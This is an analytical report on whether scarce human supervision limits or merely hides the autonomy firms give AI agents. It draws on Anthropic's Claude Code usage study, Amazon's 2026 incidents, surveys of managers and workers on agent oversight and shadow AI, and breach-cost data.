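Developers can also reduce supervision before a pull request exists, by letting the agent work without asking permission. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

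Experience may not have caused all of this. The chart of automatic approval covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust an agent from the beginning.

Anthropic's view that experienced users have changed how they supervise, rather than supervising less, is plausible, but only about a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Other times, users interrupted because the agent was slow or because they already had enough help. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. There is no way to know whether users were watching during the 91 percent of turns they did not interrupt.

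In data from other companies' agents, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex ones. Anthropic had its own model estimate these figures and regards them as upper limits. One explanation for the drop is that approving each step becomes exhausting when a task has five hundred steps instead of five.

### Could the agents handle more autonomy?

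Anthropic calls the unused autonomy of its models a "deployment overhang", and its first piece of evidence is how long Claude Code works before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that it would have jumped with each new model if only the models' ability mattered, so the smooth rise suggests that users were gradually making use of ability the models already had.

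Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Both findings have other explanations. The models improved during those months, so staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. The smooth rise may reflect people switching to new models at different times. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers took months to adopt each new release. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code on early adopters' commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and concluded that better models mattered more than practice.

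Anthropic also cites METR, which measures what AI systems can do and estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. Anthropic cautions that this estimate measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, so the five hours and the 45 minutes are not directly comparable. Users would also have good reason to keep watching an agent that fails half the time.

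A shortage of supervision could also produce an overhang. A developer who can't check two hours of an agent's work has a reason to stop it after ten minutes. But turns would also be short if the developer distrusted the agent or only wanted a small bug fixed. Anthropic did not measure how much time users had for checking, so we can't tell from its study which reason applies. Its later study of expertise reports that people spent an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code, which suggests that they weren't holding back for lack of interest. Anthropic also sells the agent and would benefit if customers gave it more to do.

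### Adding a signature, or removing one

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The *Financial Times* reported in March that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). The story looked like a clear case of a firm slowing its use of AI because it lacked adequate supervision.

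Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is right, a person was in charge throughout and still made the mistake, and a rule about AI-written code would not have applied.

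There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its procedures in general. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Treadwell also acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" across critical systems. These measures would slow changes to the checkout page but not to less important software.

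It is less clear that a shortage of reviewers was the reason. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, but Roytburg does not show that the cuts left too few people to check code.

Senior sign-off would also take a lot of time at the pace that He and colleagues recorded. Eight junior developers who each produce 44 pull requests a month would send a senior colleague 352. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 88 hours, more than half of a working month. The senior engineer would have to slow the juniors down or start approving their work without reading it.

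Reviewers can also reject agents' work. He et al. cite research in which developers accepted a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, but merged them faster. Rejections limit how much of the agents' work gets into a program, although reviewers with plenty of time would also reject bad code. Another study they cite found that the added output leaves maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers.

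Other teams, such as StrongDM and Lopopolo's group at OpenAI, removed all or nearly all human review. He et al.'s company ended up with more human review than these teams but less than is traditional. He et al. advise similar firms to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. They also recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, because a target for output alone rewards everyone for approving quickly.

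These examples can't show which response is more common. Teams that succeed without human review have reason to talk about it at conferences, while those that fail may not mention it. A firm that quietly gives its agents less work is even less likely to get news coverage.

### What an accounts office cannot copy

Reid and colleagues observed that software is easier to check than most work. A developer can run a program many times before customers see it, compare two versions line by line, and restore the old one if the new one fails. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, and expects that this could make people slower to trust agents in those fields. For example, an accountant can check whether an invoice adds up, but no automated test can prove that the goods arrived.

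Mistakes are also easier to undo in software, although reverting the code doesn't recover the sales that a shop lost in the meantime. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the agent actions it examined were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of all the actions it examined were in software engineering, and the irreversible share could rise as agents handle more payments and correspondence.

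These differences might make other departments more cautious than programmers, or less, because a check that takes an expert an hour is more tempting to skip than one that takes a minute. The likely result depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes, as in the purchasing example. Software is a poor guide here because so many of its mistakes do little harm.

Most software teams also had a formal review step long before they had agents, so He and colleagues could measure its decline. Many offices have never recorded who read a report or a letter before it went out. If agents began writing most of these documents and people stopped reading them, the offices' records would not show the change.

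## Do company surveys show firms holding back or running ahead?

Few departments outside software record who checked which work, so most of the evidence about them comes from surveys of managers. National statistics offices ask large, carefully chosen samples of firms whether they use AI and, in some countries, why they don't. Consultancies, software vendors and trade publications ask smaller groups about agents and oversight, and their headline findings often contradict each other.

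### Firms that considered AI and didn't use it

In 2025, 70 percent of EU firms that had considered AI but didn't use it gave a lack of expertise as a reason, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The next most common reasons were unclear legal consequences, at 54 percent, and data protection, at 53 percent. Only 18 percent thought AI would be of no use to them.

The 70 percent covers only firms that considered AI and rejected it. They made up 11.1 percent of firms in Eurostat's survey, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI. The survey leaves out finance, farming and businesses with fewer than ten people. Firms that cited missing expertise were therefore less than 8 percent of all those surveyed. About 20 percent used AI, and the remaining 69 percent had apparently never considered it.

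Large firms also report a lack of expertise. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026), about 10 percent of firms with more than 250 employees cited it, nearly twice as many as cited cost. The share was almost identical among firms with 50 to 249 employees. In that group, Danish firms cited a lack of expertise most often and Finnish firms third most often, although both countries are usually among Europe's leading adopters. Perhaps firms only discover what expertise they lack once they look into AI seriously.

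The Eurostat data give some support to the idea that a shortage of skilled supervisors slows autonomy, but they measure only whether firms use AI, not how much autonomy they give it. A firm counts as a user whether its AI reads amounts off invoices for a clerk or pays suppliers unattended. The expertise that firms lack may also be in choosing a product or connecting it to the accounting system, rather than in checking its output.

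American statistics come slightly closer to measuring autonomy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17 to 20 percent of businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a longer set of Census questions, found that 66 percent of firms using AI did so only to augment tasks, and more than half used it in three business functions or fewer.

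A European Commission Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 asked small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms who makes their decisions. Of these firms, 42 percent used AI or "algorithmic management", which is software that helps managers with tasks such as scheduling and staffing. Most said that people still decide, and only 2 percent fully automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). High costs and skill shortages hindered wider use.

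The two percent figure may overstate how cautious firms are, because a manager who approves a staff schedule without reading it can truthfully say that a person made the decision. Firms may also be more careful with decisions about their own employees than with routine invoices.

### Seventy-five percent in July, 56 percent in August

Private surveys cover agents directly, and some suggest that firms are holding back. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in a study sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Fortune (2025) reported that 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

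VentureBeat, a technology news site, more recently asked readers and panel members whether their firms let agents change live software after automated checks but no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the answers from two consecutive months. The first three rows below cover only firms that deploy autonomous agents.

| Share of respondents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
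|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or are building toward it | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |
| Expect human review to be their fastest-growing reliability expense | 31% | 30% |

The 56 percent consists of 32 percent that already allowed such changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24 percent that were building toward allowing them within a year. The drop from 75 percent could mean that firms took authority away from agents, or just that fewer intended to grant it.

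It could also mean that different people answered. August's sample had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with autonomous agents. People with the final say on purchases made up a larger share than in July, but the drop was just as sharp among them, so their larger share doesn't explain it. VentureBeat found the rise in firms keeping human approval statistically significant, but significance tests account for chance, not for respondents choosing whether to take part. Reported use of one company's evaluation tools also doubled in a month, which rarely happens, so the August firms probably differed somewhat from the July ones.

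The trend had gone the other way the month before. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that the share of firms that fully trusted automated evaluations nearly tripled between June and July. A manager planning for next year would be wise to wait for a few more months of data.

If firms did become more cautious in August, a shortage of reviewers is only one possible reason. Among respondents whose firms test agents before release, 61 percent had seen at least one system pass the tests and then fail customers in the past year. A firm that has stopped trusting its automated checks may keep human approval even if it has reviewers to spare. But in the July survey, firms that had been hurt by a misleading evaluation were the most likely to remove people. Perhaps those firms ran more agents, and so had both more failures and more work to review.

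The last row of the table suggests that each reviewer may face more approvals. The share of firms expecting to keep human approval more than doubled, but the share planning to increase spending on human review more than on anything else stayed the same.

### Speed before vetting

In March, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published very different findings. It had commissioned a survey of 500 leaders, from directors upward, at American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. The leaders reported that 52 percent of department-level AI initiatives were running without formal approval or oversight, and 78 percent of them said that adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks.

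EY also asked the leaders to choose between two descriptions of their company. Eighty-five percent said it prioritized speed to market and managed risks along the way, and 15 percent chose "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". Leaders whose companies vet agents thoroughly, but not exhaustively, would have had to choose the first description.

Even so, half of the leaders said their head of AI governance or ethics could independently stop an important project that failed its safety standards. Another 42 percent said stopping one required the board or the chief executive. Most of these companies therefore had someone with formal authority to stop an agent, although that person may be unaware of half of the department-level initiatives.

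EY surveyed 202 senior AI decision-makers at large American public companies. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 98 percent had a formal AI governance policy, and 47 percent said their organization had bypassed the process for an urgent deployment. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) adds that 26 percent could not detect unauthorized agents in their systems. Firms cannot count the work of undetected agents as either reviewed or unreviewed.

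The largest of these surveys covered 3,600 managers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted it, and the technology consultancy Avanade presented the results in November 2026. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that between 54 and 59 percent of managers, depending on the type of AI, said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without approval. Forty-five percent believed their staff used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable.

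Eighty-seven percent of the managers wanted faster authorization for AI projects. Of those, 91 percent also thought the approval and monitoring of AI needed to be more effective. Managers could consistently want both if the present process is slow and ineffective. If it is slow because too few people can judge the proposals, the firm will need more of those people or better tools to make the process both faster and more effective.

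The polling firm Harris asked a question closer to Aghion and Tirole's case of a superior who approves decisions without being informed about them. It surveyed 800 senior executives for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports that 72 percent would approve critical decisions by agents even when they could not review the reasons. Because this figure describes what executives would do, it doesn't show how often they have approved such decisions.

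### How one firm can appear in both headlines

The firm that gave its agent 600 of 1,000 invoices, and had clerks check only 300 of those, could appear in surveys as either holding back or running ahead. Its manager could truthfully tell one pollster that a lack of reviewers had held back the company's use of AI, and another that its agent acts without routine review.

Such overlaps are more likely when a survey asks whether something has ever happened. OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, surveyed 1,200 decision-makers in June and July 2026. EconoTimes reports that 96 percent had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one AI initiative in the past year. A company with 50 initiatives would count toward that 96 percent if governance requirements delayed one of them by a week, and toward EY's 47 percent if it had skipped its governance process for another. The two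 figures show that both things happen at many companies, but they show very little about how often.

A survey's wording can reverse its result. When EY asked respondents to choose between speed and exhaustive vetting, 85 percent chose speed. Avanade let respondents name several priorities, and 45 percent put strong governance and responsible use among their highest, while 26 percent named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Managers may have avoided exhaustive vetting because it sounds excessive, and deploying as quickly as possible because it sounds reckless.

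The meaning of "autonomous" is an even bigger problem. In its March survey, EY defined autonomous AI as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level across a wide range of domains, so the 97 percent of leaders who called its pursuit a high or essential priority were not describing the autonomy of an invoice agent. Avanade's five types of AI include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying figures between forms. Businesses have let such software run unattended for years, and that decision has little to do with a shortage of people to supervise agents.

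The terms "governance" and "oversight" are no clearer. In many of these surveys they refer to approving a project before launch, while the unreviewed share depends on how much of the agent's work people check afterwards. A committee might spend three months approving an invoice agent whose work nobody then checks. A department might also start using an agent without permission and read every line it produces. EY would count that project as lacking formal approval, even though its unreviewed share was zero.

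The results also depend on who was surveyed. EY's March survey covered only technology companies, which use agents more widely than most firms. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) reports that 81 percent of technology firms were using agents across several business units or had fully integrated them, compared with 38 percent of firms in all industries. Avanade's managers described their own teams, so they may not have known what their staff had automated, or may have preferred not to say.

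Surveys can also mislead when they ask about plans. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expectations with what they did six months later. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 the forecasts were accurate, with just over 20 percent of firms expecting to be using AI in six months and just over 21 percent doing so. But by then firms had years of practice at predicting adoption, and many are only now deciding whether to let agents act without approval. The 24 percent in VentureBeat's survey who were building toward unreviewed changes may be as overoptimistic as firms were in 2023.

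Finally, many of the sponsors sell remedies for the problems their surveys report. EY, which sells assurance, found that 92 percent of the organizations that put AI deployments through formal assurance reviews discovered problems. The number may still be right, since sponsors probably influence the choice of questions and headlines more than the counting. A company that sells governance products benefits equally from reporting that firms deploy AI without enough governance and from reporting that poor governance delays their projects. Commercial interest is therefore a reason to doubt the size of the problem, but it doesn't favor one hypothesis over the other.

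### Do firms with better controls grant more autonomy?

To show whether a shortage of supervisors slows firms down, a survey would have to measure both a firm's supervisory capacity and what it lets agents do. Some evidence suggests that capacity may be short. In a 2025 EY survey described in Crowdfund Insider's *Workers are Eager to Adopt Agentic AI* (2025), 53 percent of people managers worried that they might supervise teams that work with AI poorly. Sixty-three percent of other employees hesitated to become managers because of such teams, which could make the shortage worse. But managers' worries don't show whether their firms held agents back or went ahead anyway.

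EY's survey of December 2026 comes closest to an answer. With Oxford Economics, it questioned 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Only 6 percent said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) gives their answers alongside everyone else's:

| | Full controls | Everyone else |
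|---|---|---|
| Willing to let agents handle payments without prior approval | 54% | 33% |
| Willing to let agents handle regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% |
| Stopped every incorrect action before it took effect, if there were any | 77% | 62% |

The better-equipped organizations were more willing to grant autonomy, as the brake hypothesis predicts. If weak controls made no difference to willingness, the numbers in the first two rows should be similar in both columns. The group with full controls had only about 105 members, but in a random sample a 21-point gap would still be too large for chance to explain.

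About a third of the roughly 1,650 organizations without full controls, or around 545, were willing to let agents handle payments without prior approval, compared with 57 organizations with full controls. About nine in ten of the willing organizations therefore lacked full controls. Some of them may have good partial controls, but this result is also what we would expect under the unsupervised-deployment hypothesis. Weak controls seem to make organizations more reluctant without stopping all of them, which fits the earlier calculation in which a shortage halts some tasks and leaves others running unreviewed.

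Respondents in this survey were also willing to give agents more autonomy than their agents had. About 34 percent of all respondents were willing to let agents handle payments without prior approval, but only 21 percent said their agents could initiate financial transactions at all.

The link between controls and autonomy has several possible explanations. Good controls may make managers comfortable with delegating. A firm that has already decided to delegate may buy controls as a result, or a rich firm may spend heavily on both agents and controls. Executives who think highly of their agents may also think highly of their monitoring. The survey also measured controls, which are the tools of supervision, rather than the number of skilled people available to use them.

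Cause and effect are also hard to separate in other surveys. Shadow AI Watch reports that in Grant Thornton's survey, 74 percent of firms that had fully integrated AI were very confident of passing an independent governance audit, compared with 7 percent of firms still running pilots. The firms running pilots may be waiting until they have better governance. It's equally possible that the fully integrated firms became confident after integrating AI, or that they are overconfident, since the survey question wasn't about audits they had passed.

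Firm size is sometimes used as a rough measure of supervisory capacity, because large firms can afford more specialists. In Avanade's survey, 90 percent of companies with less than $5 billion in revenue wanted better approval, monitoring and control, compared with 70 percent of larger ones. The smaller companies may have fewer people to supervise AI, but even they had at least $500 million in revenue. Larger companies might also be more satisfied with their controls without supervising AI any better. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* describes an earlier VentureBeat survey in which 70 percent of firms with 2,500 or more employees were moving toward deploying agents without human involvement, compared with 64 percent of smaller firms. More of the large firms had also released agents that failed customers (54 percent against 48 percent), so any extra reviewers they had did not prevent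 those failures.

Good supervision can also lead a firm to take autonomy away. Sinch, a communications company, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. According to University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 74 percent of firms had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent, compared with 81 percent of those with the most mature governance. The firms with the most mature governance may have run more agents, or noticed sooner when one exposed customer data. If faster detection explains the higher figure, a firm with too few supervisors would keep a faulty agent running longer because nobody had seen the fault.

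A more useful survey would record, at the same firms on two dates, how many tasks their agents completed, how many of those a competent person checked, and how many hours the reviewers had. Firms that unexpectedly lost reviewers between the two dates would be the most informative. Suppose an accounts office lost half of its qualified clerks. The shortage would have limited the agent's work if the office gave it half as many invoices, but would have led to unsupervised use if the agent kept all its invoices and the clerks checked half as many.

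## Does hidden AI use by employees show that weak oversight drives use out of sight?

Managers can report only the AI use they know about. If employees respond to a shortage of reviewers by using AI in secret, their firm could look cautious in surveys of managers while much of its AI work goes unsupervised. Workers do admit to a lot of hidden use, but most of it seems to involve chatbots rather than agents, and a shortage of reviewers is only one possible reason for it.

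### A chatbot, a subscription and an agent

People use the term "shadow AI" for practices with very different risks. A clerk might paste a supplier's email into a personal ChatGPT account and ask for a polite reply. A purchasing department might subscribe to a contract-summarizing service without telling the IT department. A clerk might also install an agent on a work laptop and let it log in to the accounting system.

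The chatbot may leak the email or draft a bad reply, but the clerk decides whether to send it. The contract service may also leak data, but the head of purchasing knows about it and may have someone check every summary. The agent can change records by itself. Canale and Soulis (2026) stress in *Detecting Shadow AI* that such agents act with their user's privileges, so an agent on the laptop of someone who can release payments may be able to release them too. Of the three, only the agent has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, although a clerk who sends the chatbot's replies unread comes close to giving the chatbot some.

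The hidden AI uses that people report are mostly drafting and summarizing documents, writing and reviewing code, analyzing data and preparing presentations (*From Frontier to Shadow AI*, 2026). In such work, a person usually decides how to use the AI's output, so a firm can have a lot of shadow AI with very little autonomy.

Unlike chatbots, unapproved agents could also multiply, because agents write scripts and set up automations, some of which use AI themselves. Canale and Soulis argue that the total grows exponentially once these tools create new ones faster than the firm retires them. For example, if every 100 tools led to 30 new ones a month and the firm found and retired 20, the total would grow by 10 percent a month and more than triple in a year. If the firm retired 40 instead, the total would shrink by about 70 percent over the same period. Finding these tools takes skilled people,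 so a shortage of supervisors could let unapproved agents spread even if the shortage played no part in why employees installed the first ones. Canale and Soulis did not measure either rate.

### What workers admit to

The best evidence from workers themselves is in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School gives this number separately). The survey asked those who used AI how often they had done various things at work:

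| "At your work, how often have you…" | At least rarely | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% |
| Avoided revealing that you used AI | 61% | 42% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it is allowed | 56% | 38% |
| Presented AI-generated content as your own | 55% | 39% |
| Uploaded company information into a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |

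The study's headline figures come from the first column, which includes people who did something once and regretted it. Its most quoted finding, that 57 percent of employees use AI in non-transparent ways, combines the second and fourth rows. The figure is probably an average of the two, because 61 percent had avoided revealing their use and the share who did either would be at least that high.

Employees who hide their AI use sometimes still review the output, since about half of employees said they regularly check AI output or think about its limits. But hiding it weakens the next check, because a manager who believes a colleague wrote a report without AI has no particular reason to look for invented figures in it.

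The study also found that, in the 17 countries surveyed twice, 54 percent of employees used AI at work in 2022, but only 34 percent said their organization did. By 2024 employers had caught up, with the figures at 67 and 71 percent, but private use continued. Of the employees who used AI, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 percent used both.

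American office workers gave similar answers in a survey that IBM sponsored. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80 percent used AI at work and only 22 percent relied exclusively on their employer's tools. Some of those who used public tools may have had permission.

These surveys measure chatbot use far better than agent use. When the Melbourne researchers ran their survey, few office workers could have given an agent access to the accounts.

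### Who counted the unapproved agents?

The best-known figure for unapproved agents appeared in February 2026. Microsoft's *Nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents at work* reports that 29 percent of employees use them. But the notes to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) trace the figure to a survey of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025. These respondents were therefore either guessing about their colleagues or reporting their own use, and neither would show how many employees in general use unapproved agents.

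The 80 percent in that second title is also easy to misread, because a company with 100,000 employees counts toward it if one of them used one agent once in 28 days. The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage records, in which an agent counts as active if it had at least one exchange with a user or one autonomous run in that period.

People often repeat a share of companies as if it were a share of workers. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, reports an MIT finding that workers at more than 90 percent of companies use personal chatbot accounts. If 90 of 100 equally large companies each had one such worker per hundred, the 90 percent figure would be correct, but fewer than 1 percent of all workers would be using personal accounts. Similarly, the figure in KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) is a share of executives,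 most of whom may have been thinking of only a few employees.

CIO Dive, citing the security company UpGuard, reports that more than 80 percent of workers use unapproved AI tools, but a "tool" can be a chatbot that corrects spelling.

Counts from computers avoid some of these problems. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developers' machines and found that 51 percent had at least one MCP server, a connector that lets an agent use other programs or data. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. However, many of the servers may have had approval, and developers use agents more than almost anyone else, so these figures don't show how many unapproved agents there are in accounts offices.

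### What the breach figures measure

If hidden AI does serious damage, it should appear in the cost of data breaches. IBM publishes a yearly study of these, and its latest figures are alarming. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 percent in a year, and the breaches involving it cost an average of $5.39 million. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average for all breaches at $4.99 million. If the 43 percent refers to the same breaches as the two averages, those without shadow AI must have cost about $4.69 million, or $700,000 less. (The similar figure of $670,000 in ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* is from the previous year and applies to organizations with high levels of shadow AI.)

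These amounts are estimates based on interviews, not figures from company accounts. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the Ponemon Institute, which carries out the research, interviews people at organizations that have had a breach. The interviewees mark a position on a number line for each type of cost: finding and investigating the breach, notifying people, helping victims and paying fines, and losing business. The researchers then extrapolate some of the costs, including the value of lost customers. They exclude very small and very large breaches, and warn that they cannot calculate a margin of error because their sample is not scientific.

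Shadow AI may not have caused the extra $700,000, either. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI may be larger or hold more valuable data. And since all 602 organizations in the 2026 study had a breach, the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

Many of these organizations lacked basic controls. Emerging Europe reports that 35 percent had no AI governance policy, another 33 percent were still writing one, and only 29 percent regularly checked for unapproved AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* reports that 40 percent used access controls on AI models and data. The finding that 92 percent lacked proper AI access controls applies only to the one in five organizations where someone attacked an AI model or application, which is a different problem from employees using AI in secret.

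The share of organizations with a strict approval process for AI fell from 45 to 38 percent over the year, while shadow AI incidents more than doubled. This fits poorly with the idea that strict approval drives AI use out of sight. The evidence is weak, because the sample included different organizations each year and AI use was growing anyway. But it looks more like employees using AI where nobody was checking than employees avoiding a strict approval process.

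### From too few reviewers to a workaround

The claim that scarce supervision leads employees to hide their AI use assumes that firms with too few people to judge what AI may safely do will refuse requests or take months to answer them, and that employees who can't wait will use AI without approval.

There is the least evidence for the claim that a shortage of reviewers leads firms to refuse AI use. Most managers in Avanade's survey wanted faster authorization, but their answers don't show that a lack of reviewers caused the delays. Bans can also have other causes. Canale and Soulis mention that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Samsung was worried about secrecy, and having more people check the chatbot's answers wouldn't have helped. The risky use also came before the ban, so the ban can't have caused it.

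There is better evidence that employees get around refusals. Deel, a payroll and HR company, quotes Espinosa, whose firm works with medical-device companies, on a failed AI ban. About six weeks after the ban, his team traced AI-generated design documents to three engineers who had been copying text from ChatGPT through a personal Gmail tab. He said the ban "had made it invisible". Espinosa blamed approved documentation platforms that were too slow for the engineers' deadlines. The bottleneck was therefore the software, and more reviewers might not have helped.

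*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes secret AI use by blind and low-vision software professionals whose employers prohibited it. They were unwilling to give up the time AI saved them, which can be considerable for someone who must press a series of keys to find a chat message while others in a meeting wait. One participant, to whom other employees sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" to such use when colleagues were responsible and their work seemed better for it. Some use hidden from the company is therefore supervised by someone competent to judge it, although no official record would show this.

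### What bans do

In the Melbourne survey, among employees who used AI, 67 percent of those whose organization banned generative AI reported breaking policies or uploading sensitive material, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. At first sight, this suggests that bans backfire, though only 6 percent of employees reported a ban.

Part of this gap is a matter of definition, since employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist. A bigger problem is that employees who obey a ban stop using generative AI, and many of them then drop out of the comparison. Suppose 60 of 100 employees at a firm without a policy use AI, and 20 of them upload company data, which is 33 percent of users. At a similar firm with a ban, 15 use AI and 10 of them upload data, which is 67 percent. The rate among users is twice as high at the firm with the ban, although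 half as many employees upload data.

Other figures suggest that bans do reduce use. In a survey by Section, a company that sells AI training, 43 percent of knowledge workers at companies with a ban used AI regularly, compared with 64 percent at companies that had said nothing about it. Section's *Shadow AI is probably happening in your company* puts weekly use in the same two groups at roughly 23 and 33 percent. In the Melbourne survey, 27 percent of employees never used AI at work, and 14 percent of these gave a lack of approval as a reason. That is only about 4 percent of all employees, but few of those surveyed faced a ban. GRIP's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and training, study finds* describes research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in which workers saw plenty of potential in ChatGPT but employer restrictions and a lack of training held them back.

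A ban probably stops some employees from using AI and makes others more secretive. It's hard to tell how many respond each way, because these surveys compare different firms, and a bank that bans AI might also attract unusually careful people. The medical-device case follows a ban over time, but catching three engineers after the ban doesn't show how many used ChatGPT before it. Canale and Soulis cite a model in which prohibition leaves almost as much risk as the baseline policy, though that result depends on the modelers' assumptions about how well people obey.

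Deel cites a 2025 paper in *Strategic Change* that recommends controlled use of AI over prohibition. This seems sensible, since employees with a good approved tool have less to gain from a private one. But in IBM's office survey, 35 percent of workers aged 18 to 24 said they were likely to use only personal AI applications rather than company-approved ones, compared with 14 percent of older workers. Faster approval might help, but only with employees who have asked for permission and are waiting for an answer.

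### Other reasons to keep quiet

Many employees may prefer the AI tool they use at home. If a free chatbot writes better letters than the company's assistant, they have a reason to use it even when the company quickly approves requests to use AI.

Workload may also matter. The Melbourne researchers found a correlation of 0.31 between strain at work and careless or improper use of AI. Squared, that means strain accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in such use among employees. Some of the correlation may arise because people who make mistakes with AI end up under more strain.

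Unclear rules probably explain much of the hidden use. More than half of the employees who used AI had at some point been unsure whether they were allowed to, and almost one in five employees didn't know if their organization had a policy on generative AI. Section found that 26 percent of companies had no stated position. An employee who opens a chatbot at such a company isn't evading oversight, because the company has none. Writing a clear rule takes some expertise, but much less than checking everything that employees produce with AI.

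Employees may also hide AI use because they expect to lose credit for their work. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, a 2025 paper on consultants, found that managers who learned that a consultant had used ChatGPT tended to value the work less and assume that it had taken less effort. An employee who expects this reaction will keep quiet even if approval is instant and reviewers are plentiful. More reviewers could even make employees more likely to hide their AI use, since more people would judge their work. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which Canale and Soulis cite, 52 percent of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

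*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* recommends that firms require disclosure and make managers share the risk with staff. It also notes that tracking employees' use burdens managers. A firm with few supervisors may therefore leave AI use hidden because it can't spare anyone to investigate, whatever employees' reasons for hiding it.

### When the brake works only on paper

A firm can slow its official use of agents while unsupervised use grows. Suppose an accounts office can check only 300 of its 1,000 monthly invoices, and the finance director refuses to let the agent's work through unchecked. The office caps its agent at 300 invoices, and the clerks must enter the other 700 by hand. When they fall behind, some quietly run 200 of those invoices through agents on their own laptops, reading the results when they have time.

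| | Approved agent | Clerks' own agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices handled | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Checked by a person | 300 | 80 | 380 |
| Unreviewed | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Unreviewed share | 0% | 60% | 24% |

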